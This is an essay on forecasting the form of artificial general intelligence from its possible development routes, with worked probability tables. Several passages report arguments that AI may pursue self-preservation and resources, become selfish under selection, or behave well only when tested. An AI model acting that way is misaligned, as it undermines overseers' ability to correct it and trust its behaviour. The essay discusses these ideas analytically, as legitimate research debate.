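# Predicting the Form of Artificial General Intelligence When Its Mechanism Is Unknown

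## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence, or general AI, is an AI system that can achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. For decades, people have tried to predict what such a system could do, what goals it would have, and whether it would be one machine or thousands of copies. This is hard because nobody knows for certain which method will lead to general AI, and today's most successful methods produce systems whose inner workings even their makers cannot fully explain. Humans are the only highly intelligent creatures that anyone knows well, so most forecasts use them as a model, often implicitly.

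The usual comparison is with flight. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, but not what an aeroplane would look like. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Hayes and Ford develop this comparison. Early inventors fixed beaks to the front of their machines and tried to make wings that flapped, an idea still found in a 1911 textbook. Hayes and Ford think this was sensible, because when nobody knew how birds flew, copying as much of the bird as possible was a way to find out which parts mattered. Progress came when the Wright brothers split the problem into power-to-weight ratio, lift, lateral stability, and pitch and yaw control, and solved these one at a time with things no bird has, such as vertical fins and launch catapults. The resulting machines can fly at three times the speed of sound, but they cannot land on a branch as birds do.

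Aeroplanes and nearly all birds share the aerofoil, the wing shape that produces lift. According to Hayes and Ford, nobody discovered it by looking at birds, because a bird's wing is too complex and flexible to suggest it. Experimenters found it using artificial wings, and after that anyone could recognise it in a bird's wing. So birds did carry information about the form of aeroplanes, but nobody could use it beforehand because they couldn't yet tell the essential shape from incidental features such as feathers.

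An online essay, *Brains planes blimps and algorithms*, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. It argues that a plane looks a good deal like a bird when compared with a blimp, and that the Wrights spent a lot of time studying birds. The argument has some merit. In a letter of May 1900, reprinted in Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, Wilbur Wright described how buzzards regain their balance by twisting their wing tips, which is close to how the brothers steered their machines. He had flown a kite with twisting wings the summer before, so the buzzards may only have confirmed the idea. Whether a plane is "like a bird" depends on whether the question is how it stays up or how it is powered.

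Birds also did not settle how large a flying machine could be. The astronomer Simon Newcomb thought it certain that no combination of known materials, machines and forces would carry people long distances through the air, in a passage that Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* later quoted. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of an article he wrote, gives one of his reasons, which is that a machine's weight grows with the cube of its length if an inventor enlarges it without changing its design. Doubling every dimension multiplies the weight by eight but the wing area by only four, so each square metre of wing must carry twice the load. The arithmetic is right, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so a machine that flies about 1.4 times as fast can carry that load, and engineers were free to change the design.

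In a 1909 deposition, Wilbur Wright said it was reasonable to suppose that people might fly, since insects, fish, reptiles, birds and mammals were all flying every day despite their very dissimilar bodies. This variety gave a better reason for optimism than birds alone, but we have no comparable range of examples for high intelligence.

### Route, mechanism and form

Three terms help keep the questions apart. The *route* to a system is the process that produces it, including what that process optimises, its data, its hardware and its starting point. The *mechanism* is what happens inside the finished system when it operates. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) defines a mechanism as a combination of structures and processes. The *form* is what the finished system is like, including its pattern of abilities, its goals and dispositions, and whether it is one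 lasting individual, many copies or a group. With the first aeroplanes, the route was the Wrights' piecemeal engineering, the mechanism was an engine pushing aerofoils through the air, and the form was a machine that took off from a rail and had wings that twisted but did not flap.

"General AI" needs more care because intelligence has no agreed definition. Rosenbloom notes that the AI researcher Shane Legg listed 71 of them. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems and attain goals in a wide variety of environments, and credits this definition to Legg. The definition of general AI above follows it. Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist, treats the ability to adapt to a kind of environment the agent has never met as the telling sign of intelligence. Some authors add that general AI must perform at least as well as a human. Rosenbloom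 says a "general agent" is typically measured against the human range of goals, but leaves that range out of the definition itself.

Once someone has built general AI, everyone will know at least one route to it, but they may still not understand its mechanism. The philosopher and AI researcher Sloman (1996) gave an early example of this problem in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* Experimenters had used genetic algorithms, which breed and select programs over many generations, to evolve neural networks that controlled a robot. Some of the networks worked but seemed impossible to understand, and he compared them to old software that had grown for years without discipline. He still saw hope of understanding them, because a system that is unintelligible at one level may have a clear description at a higher one, if researchers find the right concepts.

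The two kinds of ignorance enter a forecast in different places. For any feature of form, say a tendency to pursue long-term plans of its own, the probability is a sum over routes:

P(feature) = Σ P(route) × P(feature | route)

Suppose a forecaster gives one route a 60% chance of being the one that produces AGI, and thinks a given feature is 70% likely if it does. The forecaster gives all other routes together 40%, and thinks the feature is 20% likely on those. The overall probability of the feature is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50. If the forecaster then learns for certain that the first route will produce AGI, that probability rises to 0.70. The remaining uncertainty is largely about what that route puts inside the system, and further evidence about which route succeeds would not remove it.

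### The space of possible minds

A forecast of form also needs some idea of the alternatives. These are usually called the space of possible minds, after Sloman's 1984 paper "The structure of the space of possible minds". Shanahan explains that this space includes the minds that evolved on Earth, any extraterrestrial ones, forms of life that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build.

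Sloman was mainly concerned with the structure of the space of possible minds. In passages that Ball (2022) quotes in *The Book of Minds*, he wrote that the space has many discontinuities and that "there will be not two but many extremes". He rejected the idea that minds lie along a line, with thermostats at one end and people near the other, and also the idea that a single boundary separates minds from everything else. He wanted researchers to survey what different systems can and cannot do, and then explain what gives each its abilities.

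His 1996 paper gives examples of what he meant by a discontinuity. Making a system faster is a smooth change. Moving from a logic that handles only whole statements to one that can also express "every" and "some" is a jump. So is moving from a reactive system, which responds as soon as a trigger appears, to a deliberative one, which represents several possible actions, compares them and picks one before acting. If minds lay along a smooth line, a system halfway to human performance would have roughly half-developed versions of human abilities, and a forecaster could interpolate, but interpolation fails across a discontinuity.

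Sloman distinguished the space of designs from the space of requirements, which he called niches, and held that there is generally no unique design for a given set of requirements. Any definition of general AI is a set of requirements, so meeting it leaves much of the form open. He also considered which changes can lead from one design to another. Frog spawn becomes a tadpole and then a frog, but he suspected that no change to its surroundings would turn a frog's egg into a giraffe. Likewise, a possible mind may be unreachable from a particular starting point.

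The size of the space of possible minds matters less than people often suppose. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, argues that the number of possible minds is infinite, because one can copy a mind, change its favourite number from N to N + 1, and repeat without end. The roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived are then a vanishing fraction of the whole. But this proof counts a change of favourite number as a new mind, so it doesn't show how different the next mind that somebody builds will be from ours. That depends on where in the space the development route leads. Yampolskiy also sorts designs by origin, into copied, evolved and explicitly designed, which is closer to what a forecaster needs.

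Later maps divide the space differently. *Cognition spaces* (2026) arranges natural, artificial and hybrid systems by scale, from simple cells through insect swarms and ecosystems to humans and AI. Its inclusion of swarms and ecosystems is a useful reminder that a mind might be a collective. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan uses only two dimensions to sharpen a question about consciousness. He asks how we should regard an entity whose behaviour is as complex as a human society's and completely inscrutable to us.

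Calling such a system "alien" is of little use to a forecaster because the word can mean several things, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out. It can mean that observers cannot access the system's internal organisation, as with the thinking ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*. It can also mean that the system outperforms humans on some dimensions and is merely different on others, or that it pursues research that makes scientific sense but that no existing community would be likely to think of. In the terms above, the first meaning concerns mechanism and the second concerns form, and a system could easily be alien in one respect and familiar in the other.

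### How a large language model is made

Most of today's strongest AI systems are large language models, and the way they are built is known in outline. Developers start with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are random at first. They also gather a huge body of text, mostly human writing, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

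In *pretraining*, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the text is "the cat sat on the mat", and after "the cat sat on the" the network gives "mat" a probability of 0.20. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that number, −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. An algorithm works out which way to nudge each weight to lower the penalty, and nudges them all a little. If "mat" now gets 0.21, the penalty drops to 1.56. This goes on over trillions of tokens, and the quantity that training pushes down is the average penalty:

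L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

The formula has no terms for grammar, arithmetic or other people's intentions. The network learns these to the extent that they help it predict, and no engineer specifies how. By the end of pretraining, it can continue almost any document in the same style, whether a recipe or a villain's speech.

*Post-training* turns this predictor into something that answers questions and carries out tasks. Developers usually start by training the model to predict examples of good answers. They then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes several attempts at a task, a scorer gives each attempt a reward, and the algorithm makes the kind of output that scored well more probable. The scorer may be another model trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, or a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests. If three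 attempts out of ten pass, training reinforces whatever those three did, whether or not a person would have done it that way.

Rosenbloom uses "pretraining" more broadly, for any learning that finishes before use begins. Both phases count in his sense, because a model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use.

The flight comparison also starts to weaken here, because pretraining a model on human text is close to training an aeroplane on millions of recordings of birds, and nobody built aeroplanes that way. The argument that AI won't be like us because planes don't flap leaves out this training on human text.

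As of December 2026, the strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. They are much less reliable at controlling robots. People disagree about whether such systems already count as general AI, partly because they disagree about how broad a system's abilities must be and whether "human-level" is the right standard.

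### Three inferences

Most claims about the form of general AI rest on one or more of three inferences: from how the AI is developed to the form it takes, from humans to other minds, and from a human concept to an AI system. Each inference can be wrong even if the others are right.

People have long worried that a machine cleverer than us would be hungry for power. Hayes and Ford attributed such fears to the idea that a superhuman intelligence would also have superhuman political ambition and be open to human moral temptation. They remarked that even Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, does not require these traits.

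If the claim is an inference from route to form, it says that the process that made the machine would also tend to make it ambitious, though this may depend on whether the machine is a network trained on human text or one trained only on rewards. If it is an inference from humans, it says that cleverness and ambition will go together elsewhere because they go together in us, although in us both came from primates competing in groups. The worry could still be right. Yampolskiy cites an argument by Steve Omohundro that relies on economic reasoning instead of human psychology, and concludes that an intelligent machine with almost any goal will want to acquire resources and protect itself.

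The inference from concept to system is the easiest to overlook. It is unclear, for example, what ambition would be in a model that runs as thousands of separate copies. *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (Sloman, 2010) argues that researchers lack good concepts for comparing designs, and that artificial designs can vary even more than biological ones because they face fewer constraints. If introspection, Sloman's example, means only that a system uses information about its own states, then a program that checks whether two stored values are equal introspects, and nearly every program is self-conscious. Most designers mean something more, so Sloman adds the requirements that part of the system must observe the rest while it runs and must store high-level descriptions of what it finds for later use.

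*Minds talk synopsis* (2026) warns that too narrow a view of minds invites people both to humanise AI and to dismiss human thought as mere mechanical calculation. AISB, a British society for AI research, published the synopsis, which summarises a talk by Ball.

### An order of work

A forecaster can take the inferences one at a time, roughly like this:

1. State the claim about form precisely enough that it could turn out false. "It will be alien" fails this test. "It will do better at mathematics than at handling a robot" passes.

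2. List the routes that might lead to general AI, give each a probability, and ask how likely the claimed feature would be if that route succeeded.

3. Spend most effort on the training of language models, because there predictions can be checked against systems that already exist.

4. Ask what the human case adds. It is one example, and the people doing the reasoning belong to it, which distorts the sample. Then see whether animals and existing AI systems change the answer.

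5. Look for alternatives that nobody thought of because they resemble nothing familiar.

6. Check that the words in the claim apply to the system at all, and keep, narrow or replace them accordingly.

7. Put a number on the claim, and write down what would change it.

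## Listing the routes to general AI and what each implies

A forecaster who wants to derive the form of general AI from the way people build it starts by listing four parts of each route: the objective, the data, the hardware and the starting point. The objective is what the process optimises, and it determines which abilities get stronger. The data limit what the system can learn about, and the hardware sets its speed and memory. The starting point is what the system has before optimisation begins, which can be almost nothing or, in one route, a complete adult mind.

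Five routes cover most of what people have proposed.

| Route | What it optimises | Data | Hardware | Starting point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying a brain | The match between the software and one particular brain | Scans and recordings of that brain | Very large computers | An adult human mind with its memories |
| Evolutionary search | Survival and copying, or a score that designers choose | The environment the variants live in | Enough to run huge numbers of variants | Simple programs |
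| Hand-written rules | Nothing automatically; programmers revise the rules until they work | What experts can put into words | Modest | The programmers' theory of the subject |
| Scaling language models | Prediction of text, then reward | Mostly human text, then the model's own attempts | Data centres full of AI chips | Random weights |
| Many specialised agents | Each agent's own job; nobody optimises the whole | Each agent's own data and tools | Computers belonging to many owners | Agents that already exist |

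### Copying a human brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes a way to get general intelligence into a computer without designing it. Researchers would scan one particular brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model on a powerful computer with a simulated body. The result is an emulation, which has to reproduce the brain's internal chain of cause and effect, whereas a simulation only has to produce similar outward behaviour.

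People emulating a brain in software would not need to know why the brain works. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the economist Robin Hanson compares the process with moving an old program to a new computer. If a programmer makes the new machine behave like the old one, the program will run even if nobody remembers how it works. Sandberg and Bostrom think something similar holds for brains, although researchers would need some understanding to know which data matter and to test the result. So people could know a lot about the form of such a system in advance, including its sense of humour, without understanding how it thinks.

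Whole brain emulation works only if everything below some level of detail in the brain can be ignored. A computer has such a level, because an emulator can track the bits and ignore the electric currents that carry them. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels for the brain, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most experts thought that levels four to six, which range from the firing of individual neurons to the concentrations of chemicals inside them, would be enough. Emulation won't work if molecular events turn out to affect behaviour at every level above them.

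Brain emulation is a long route to general AI. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that no method could yet record every spike of nearly every neuron in any animal's brain, and that nobody knows which biological details a faithful copy needs. Mapping neurons has progressed faster than recording them. The cost of tracing one neuron fell from about $16,500 in the first map of a worm's nervous system to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Google has since mapped the central nervous system of a male fruit fly, which has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. The startup Eon Systems has connected a model of a fly's brain to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons,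 about half a million times as many as the fly. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, by a researcher who worked on the 2025 report, expects a human brain to run on a computer within decades but not within years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate.

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, worked out the consequences of brain emulation in more detail than anyone else has. An "em", his word for an emulation, would keep the mental habits of the person scanned. It could run a thousand times faster or slower than a human, and its owner could copy it. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and he expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans. Because brains would remain poorly understood, people could make only a limited set of useful tweaks to an em. General AI built this way would have a human pattern of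 abilities, but its society would be unlike any human one.

A critic writing for Econlib (2016) points out that Hanson often reasons that ems will do what humans typically do, because they are copies of humans, yet he also expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. The critic asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people they can find. Hanson does allow for selection, since he expects ems to be workaholics and about as elite as Olympic gold medallists. But the objection limits how much a forecaster can infer from the route alone, because copying brains keeps an em's dispositions within the human range, and where they fall in that range depends on whom employers copy.

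A chatbot trained on one person's writing is not a brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model can imitate the author's style and opinions, but the diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the author's brain. If a user asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make up a memory of it. An emulation would either remember the event or say that it doesn't.

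### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search would breed and select programs, as experimenters did with the robot controllers that Sloman found hard to understand, but on a far larger scale. Natural evolution produced human intelligence in roughly this way. The main doubt about this route is whether anyone could get enough computing power to repeat a process that took billions of years.

The result of the search depends on who does the selecting. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will undergo natural selection whether or not anyone intends it. He uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the differences. AI systems in a competitive economy meet all three. Natural selection usually makes creatures selfish and eager to dominate, so Hendrycks expects it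 to do the same to AI.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that these conditions are only a minimum, and that a process can meet them while differing greatly from evolution in the wild. Natural evolution mostly works through small, blind changes passed from parent to offspring, whereas AI developers can foresee some effects of a change, borrow ideas from competitors, and redesign a system from scratch. Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison. Only some lineages of farm animals survived, as in the wild, but breeders were selecting for traits such as docility. They do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be a grave danger.

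The reply counters the claim that competition by itself makes AI selfish, but it is less reassuring about traits that breeders can't see. If a developer keeps whichever system does best on a set of tests, a system that behaves well only during tests will survive as easily as one that always behaves well. A forecast for this route should therefore state who or what does the selecting and what they can observe. Blind selection tends to favor self-preservation and competition for resources, while directed selection tends to favor whatever the selectors can measure and reward.

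Some selection also acts on systems that come from the other routes, because companies drop models that sell badly and build on those that sell well. A forecaster who gives evolutionary search almost no chance of producing general AI still has to consider selection pressure.

### Hand-written rules and symbols

Early AI researchers often tried to program intelligence by hand. They represented facts as symbols and wrote rules for combining them, much like the rules a logician uses to derive a theorem from axioms. Of all the routes, this one gives the clearest view of the mechanism, because people write every part of it. The system's abilities would depend on how explicitly people can describe their own. Its goals would be whatever its programmers wrote, including any mistakes.

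Few people now expect this method to produce general AI by itself. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind mention systems that make little use of learning as one of two alternatives to today's methods, and see no sign that either is close to competitive. They also cite the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods which can use more computing eventually beat approaches built on human expertise. In chess and Go, for example, search and learning did better than hand-coded knowledge once computers were fast enough.

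Rules are still used as parts of other systems. A language model relies on rule-based machinery for steps that need exactness when it writes and runs a program or submits a proof to a checker. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) lists hybrid approaches as a separate category, alongside symbolic, emergentist and universalist ones. Emergentist approaches let intelligence arise from simple learning units, and universalist approaches try to approximate a mathematical ideal of intelligence. A forecaster can put the probability that general AI will be purely rule-based below 1% and still expect it to contain many rules.

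### Scaling up language models

Most of the money and talent in AI goes to this route. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) base Google DeepMind's safety plan on the "current paradigm continuation" assumption, that today's methods will remain the dominant way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. They say this would be false if progress stalled before AI became capable enough to cause severe harm, or if a new paradigm replaced the current one.

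They argue against a stall on the grounds that growth in computing, data and algorithmic efficiency drove past progress, can plausibly continue at recent rates until about 2030, and should keep producing more capable systems. The computing used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. One study they rely on concludes that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computing as was used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Another finds that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months.

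They argue against a new paradigm because the current one has a large head start in money and expertise, few people will fund alternatives while it keeps delivering, and no mature alternative shows similar promise. They acknowledge that this case is not decisive and note, as a counterargument, that the rising cost of training gives developers a reason to look for something cheaper.

The first half of the argument has held up well since its publication in April 2025. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of routes beyond human-level AI, lists recent results from AI systems, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The second half is weaker. A head start explains where investment goes, but it doesn't show that no better method exists,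 and people would also have seen no competitor shortly before many past shifts. A weight of around 0.7 for this route seems defensible, but 0.95 seems too high.

The assumption also covers more than language models. Shah and colleagues define the paradigm as scaling up computing and data, using learning and search to turn these into abilities, and finding more efficient algorithms. That definition includes AlphaGo, which reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. Its first version learned from human games, but a later one reached that strength by playing only against itself. The paradigm could therefore continue while its data changed from human writing to the systems' own experience. A shortage of text could encourage this change. Genewein and colleagues expect high-quality text to run short later this decade and suggest simulations and interactive environments as substitutes. Such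 a change would alter the entry in the data column and might alter the form of general AI. A forecaster who is 90% sure that the paradigm will continue should be less sure that general AI will come mainly from human text.

Systems built by this route as it stands today would probably be strong where people have written a lot or where a program can check the answers, and weaker where neither is true, as with handling objects. Their goals are much harder to predict, because training rewards outputs, and many different internal aims could lead to the same outputs.

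### Many specialised agents

General AI might also be a group of agents, meaning AI systems that can take actions such as searching the web or running code. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "patchwork AGI" made of agents that are not general individually. In its example, a group of agents produces a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent receives the request, then asks a second to find news and company filings, a third to extract the revenue figures from them, and a fourth to write code that analyses the trend. The first agent then combines the results.

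Their main reason for expecting this is economic. The strongest model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers respond by offering many specialised agents. Standard protocols let agents find one another and exchange work. If connecting them is cheap, the network grows dense and its collective ability rises; otherwise it remains sparse.

Nobody would design the resulting system as a whole, and it would have no single memory or training objective. Tomašev and colleagues note that group agents such as companies can have aims that differ from those of their members. The system might also arrive unnoticed, because developers test models individually. To detect it, Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for networks that routinely solve tasks no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. The system could also include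 humans. If the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow tasks, Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

The technical part of this argument has weakened since 2025. Tomašev and colleagues cited evidence that most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person more than about three hours. The strongest models can now complete much longer tasks, so general AI is less likely to require a group of models. The economic part still mostly holds, since a company with a day-long task still has no reason to pay for the best model on each routine step.

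A forecaster also has to ask how different the agents are from one another. Many may be copies of one base model with different instructions and tools. Tomašev and colleagues see this as an advantage because it should reduce conflict within the group. But copies also share blind spots, so they would fill fewer of each other's gaps than truly different systems would.

### What holds on every route

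Some properties follow from the fact that a system is software, whichever route produced it. Genewein and colleagues list several:

- Its operators can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and can back it up, pause it and restart it.
- They can move it to another computer, and run it faster or slower.
- More computing gives it faster input and output, more working memory and more room to think.

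Hanson reached many of the same conclusions about ems from a very different starting point, which is a good sign that these conclusions don't depend on the route to general AI.

These properties assume ordinary digital hardware. Genewein and colleagues mention that analogue computing could in principle use less energy, but a system whose abilities depended on the physical quirks of one analogue device might be very hard to copy. A patchwork is a more likely exception, because copying one would require copying agents that belong to many companies, and any humans who take part can't be copied.

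Several limits also apply to every route. No signal travels faster than light, every computation that erases information uses energy, and some problems have no program that solves every case. Experiments on living organisms or whole economies take time unless researchers can simulate them accurately enough. These limits rule out an all-powerful AI, but Genewein and colleagues point out that they don't settle whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

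One item on their list does depend on the route. Copies of the same neural network can pool what they learn, because the training algorithm can average the adjustments from each copy's experience and apply the result to all of them. Copies of an emulated brain start with identical memories and then diverge, and it is hard to see how they could merge again if, as Hanson assumes, nobody can usefully reorganise an em. Forecasts that both predict copying can therefore differ on whether a million copies amount to one very experienced individual or a million separate ones.

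How a system forms concepts also depends on more than its hardware. Genewein and colleagues discuss computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that humans take in and give out information very slowly compared with how much they can process, which forces them to build compact models of the world and of one another. Machines with fast connections face less of this pressure and might form different abstractions, or fewer. This concern is reasonable for a system that learns from scratch. An emulated brain, however, would start with human abstractions, and a language model picks up many of them from human text, though Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is enough.

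The route to general AI affects whether the system's abilities match the human pattern, what goals it has, whether it is one system or several, and whether anyone will notice its arrival.

### Adding up the routes

When a property depends on the route, its probability is the weighted sum introduced earlier, P(form) = Σ P(route) × P(form given route). The route probabilities must add up to 1, so the listed routes must not overlap, and one entry must cover methods that nobody has worked out yet.

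Here, the claim that general AI's abilities will be uneven by human standards means that the first general AI will outdo specialists at some mental tasks and fail at others that most adults manage. This definition makes the claim testable. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Route | P(uneven given route) | First weights | Product | Second weights | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
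| Language models | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.665 | 0.30 | 0.285 |
| Brain copying | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| A new learning method | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.150 | 0.65 | 0.390 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The value for language models is high because their abilities are already uneven. Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level general AI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are but lack breadth. The remaining 0.05 allows for further training filling the gaps first. An emulated brain would have roughly the abilities of the person it came from, and its 0.05 allows for a faulty copy that loses some functions and improves others.

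The 0.60 for a new method mostly reflects ignorance, with a slight lean towards unevenness. The reason for the lean is that, as Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, any system with limited resources does better by concentrating on some tasks than by spreading itself over all of them. Human abilities are also specialised, shaped by what our ancestors needed to survive, and an AI system has no particular reason to specialise in the same things. However, the method they favour would learn how the world works mainly by predicting its observations, and would use this model to plan and to pick up new tasks quickly. A system that learned new tasks as fast as a person does might not keep obvious gaps in its abilities for long.

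Among the other routes, rules alone get too little weight to affect the rounded total, and evolutionary search counts as a new learning method. Groups of agents count as language models here because nearly all such agents are built on them, but unevenness may be less likely in a varied group, whose members might make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose 0.20 of the 0.70 assigned to language models goes to groups, and the probability of unevenness is 0.80 for them. The language model part becomes 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.635, and the total falls from 0.82 to 0.79, a change small enough to ignore in a forecast this rough.

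Shifting weight to new methods matters more. The second set of weights moves 0.40 from language models to new methods, which lowers the answer by 0.40 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.14. The weights matter only to the extent that the routes imply different things. For example, they barely affect the probability that operators will be able to copy a general AI, because that probability is close to 1 for nearly every route.

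The sum also shows where more research would help. Under the second weights, raising the vague estimate of 0.60 to 0.90 changes the total to 0.87, and lowering it to 0.30 changes the total to 0.48. Someone who believes language models will fail must either say something specific about what will replace them or accept a wide range of answers.

Routes can mix, so the forecaster needs a rule for classifying hybrids, such as going by the process that supplied most of the system's abilities. One route can also lead to another. Genewein and colleagues treat AI systems that speed up AI research as a separate pathway beyond human-level AI, and such systems could discover the method that replaces them. If language models did this, they would have been essential to reaching general AI without resembling it.

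### Two old predictions

In his 1979 book *Godel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought any program that could would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by brute force, simulating millions of possible plays every second and choosing the one with the best outcome, according to the Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines*.

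Writing down the four parts of the route would have helped here. For a program like Deep Blue, the process optimises the position on the board, the starting point is the rules of chess, and the hardware is a very fast computer. None of these could produce boredom or an interest in poetry. Hofstadter had in effect listed only one route to unbeatable chess, through general intelligence. If he had given that route a probability of 0.8 and chess-specific search 0.2, the chance that the first unbeatable chess program would be generally intelligent would have been 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. That forecast would still have favoured the wrong outcome, but it would have given the actual outcome a 0.2 chance.

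The idea of the search route was available at the time, since computers were already playing good checkers by 1965. Davis recalls finding the prediction far-fetched even in 1979, though he says hindsight may be affecting his memory. Hofstadter later said that Kasparov's defeat, and then the success of Go programs, made him reconsider. In *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he says he had expected it to take hundreds of years for anything to come close to the human mind.

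The second prediction came from the rule-based era, when researchers thought logic was the hard part of intelligence and perception the easy part. *The Universal Robot*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, describes the results. By 1965 programs were proving theorems in logic and geometry and solving calculus problems. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often did much worse than a six-month-old child.

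Here the researchers had the right route but derived the wrong form from it. A rule-based system can do what its programmers can spell out. People learn calculus from books that state the rules, so programmers could state them too, but nobody could write down how they recognise a block. The table's entry for data, "what experts can put into words", already implies that programs would prove theorems before they could recognise blocks. The researchers seem to have relied on their own sense of what is difficult. Goldfeder and colleagues explain that this sense misleads us because the things that come most naturally to people are those that mattered most for survival, and they need not be simple.

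Both tests use hindsight, which makes it easy to fill in a table correctly. But they do show that the method would have needed only information available at the time.

### Typical errors

Leaving out a route, as Hofstadter did, is the hardest error for the person making the list to notice. One remedy is to compare lists that divide the field differently. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* sorts approaches by design and includes hybrids, which are easy to miss in a list sorted by process, but it has no obvious place for copying a brain. The other remedy is to include an entry for unknown methods and give it significant probability.

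Another common error is to treat a favourite route as certain. Hanson's book assumes that emulations will be cheap and works out what follows. This is a good way to estimate P(form given route), but a reader who forgets the assumption may take the result for a forecast. Hanson also expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human-level abilities when emulations arrived. The order now looks likely to be the reverse, since emulation is still at the stage of the fruit fly while language models are producing new mathematics. Shah and colleagues are more careful. They offer their assumption as a basis for planning and admit that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a new paradigm took over. But their reasons for relying on it are partly practical, and such reasons don't always make a route more probable.

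People also mistakenly apply the limits of one route to another. The failures in vision that Moravec described were those of programs following hand-written rules, and computer vision improved greatly once researchers trained large neural networks on big collections of labelled images. Controlling a robot's body, the other half of the problem, has improved less and is still a weakness of the strongest systems. Similarly, a shortage of text could slow down systems that learn mainly by predicting human writing, but it has no bearing on emulated brains and little on a system that learns by playing against itself. Its effect is uncertain even for language models, since the study of training runs that Shah and colleagues cite concluded that data would not hold back scaling before 2030.

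A mathematical proof does not protect against this error, because every proof has assumptions. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a truly general AI is not feasible, based on the "no free lunch" theorem that, roughly, no learning method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. But the theorem weights all problems equally, including countless patternless ones that nobody will ever face. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a theoretical agent that is provably the best on average when simpler environments count for more. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it shows that the verdict on generality depends on how problems are weighted. Before applying a limit to a new route, a forecaster should find the assumption behind the limit and check whether it holds for that route.

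## Predicting the form of language models from how they are trained

Developers have followed one route, scaling up language models, far enough that predictions of form can be compared with finished systems. Still, people who know the training process well have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *The space of minds* (2025), concludes that language models are a kind of intelligence unlike any animal's. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that the best way to predict an AI assistant is to treat it as a character, usually a human-like one.

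Karpathy reasons mostly from the training objective and Marks and colleagues mostly from the data, though they don't disagree about how training works. The two approaches are hard to tell apart during pretraining because the objective is to predict the data. They become easier to distinguish later, when developers reward a model for solving problems, and that part of training has been growing.

### The pressures on animals and on language models

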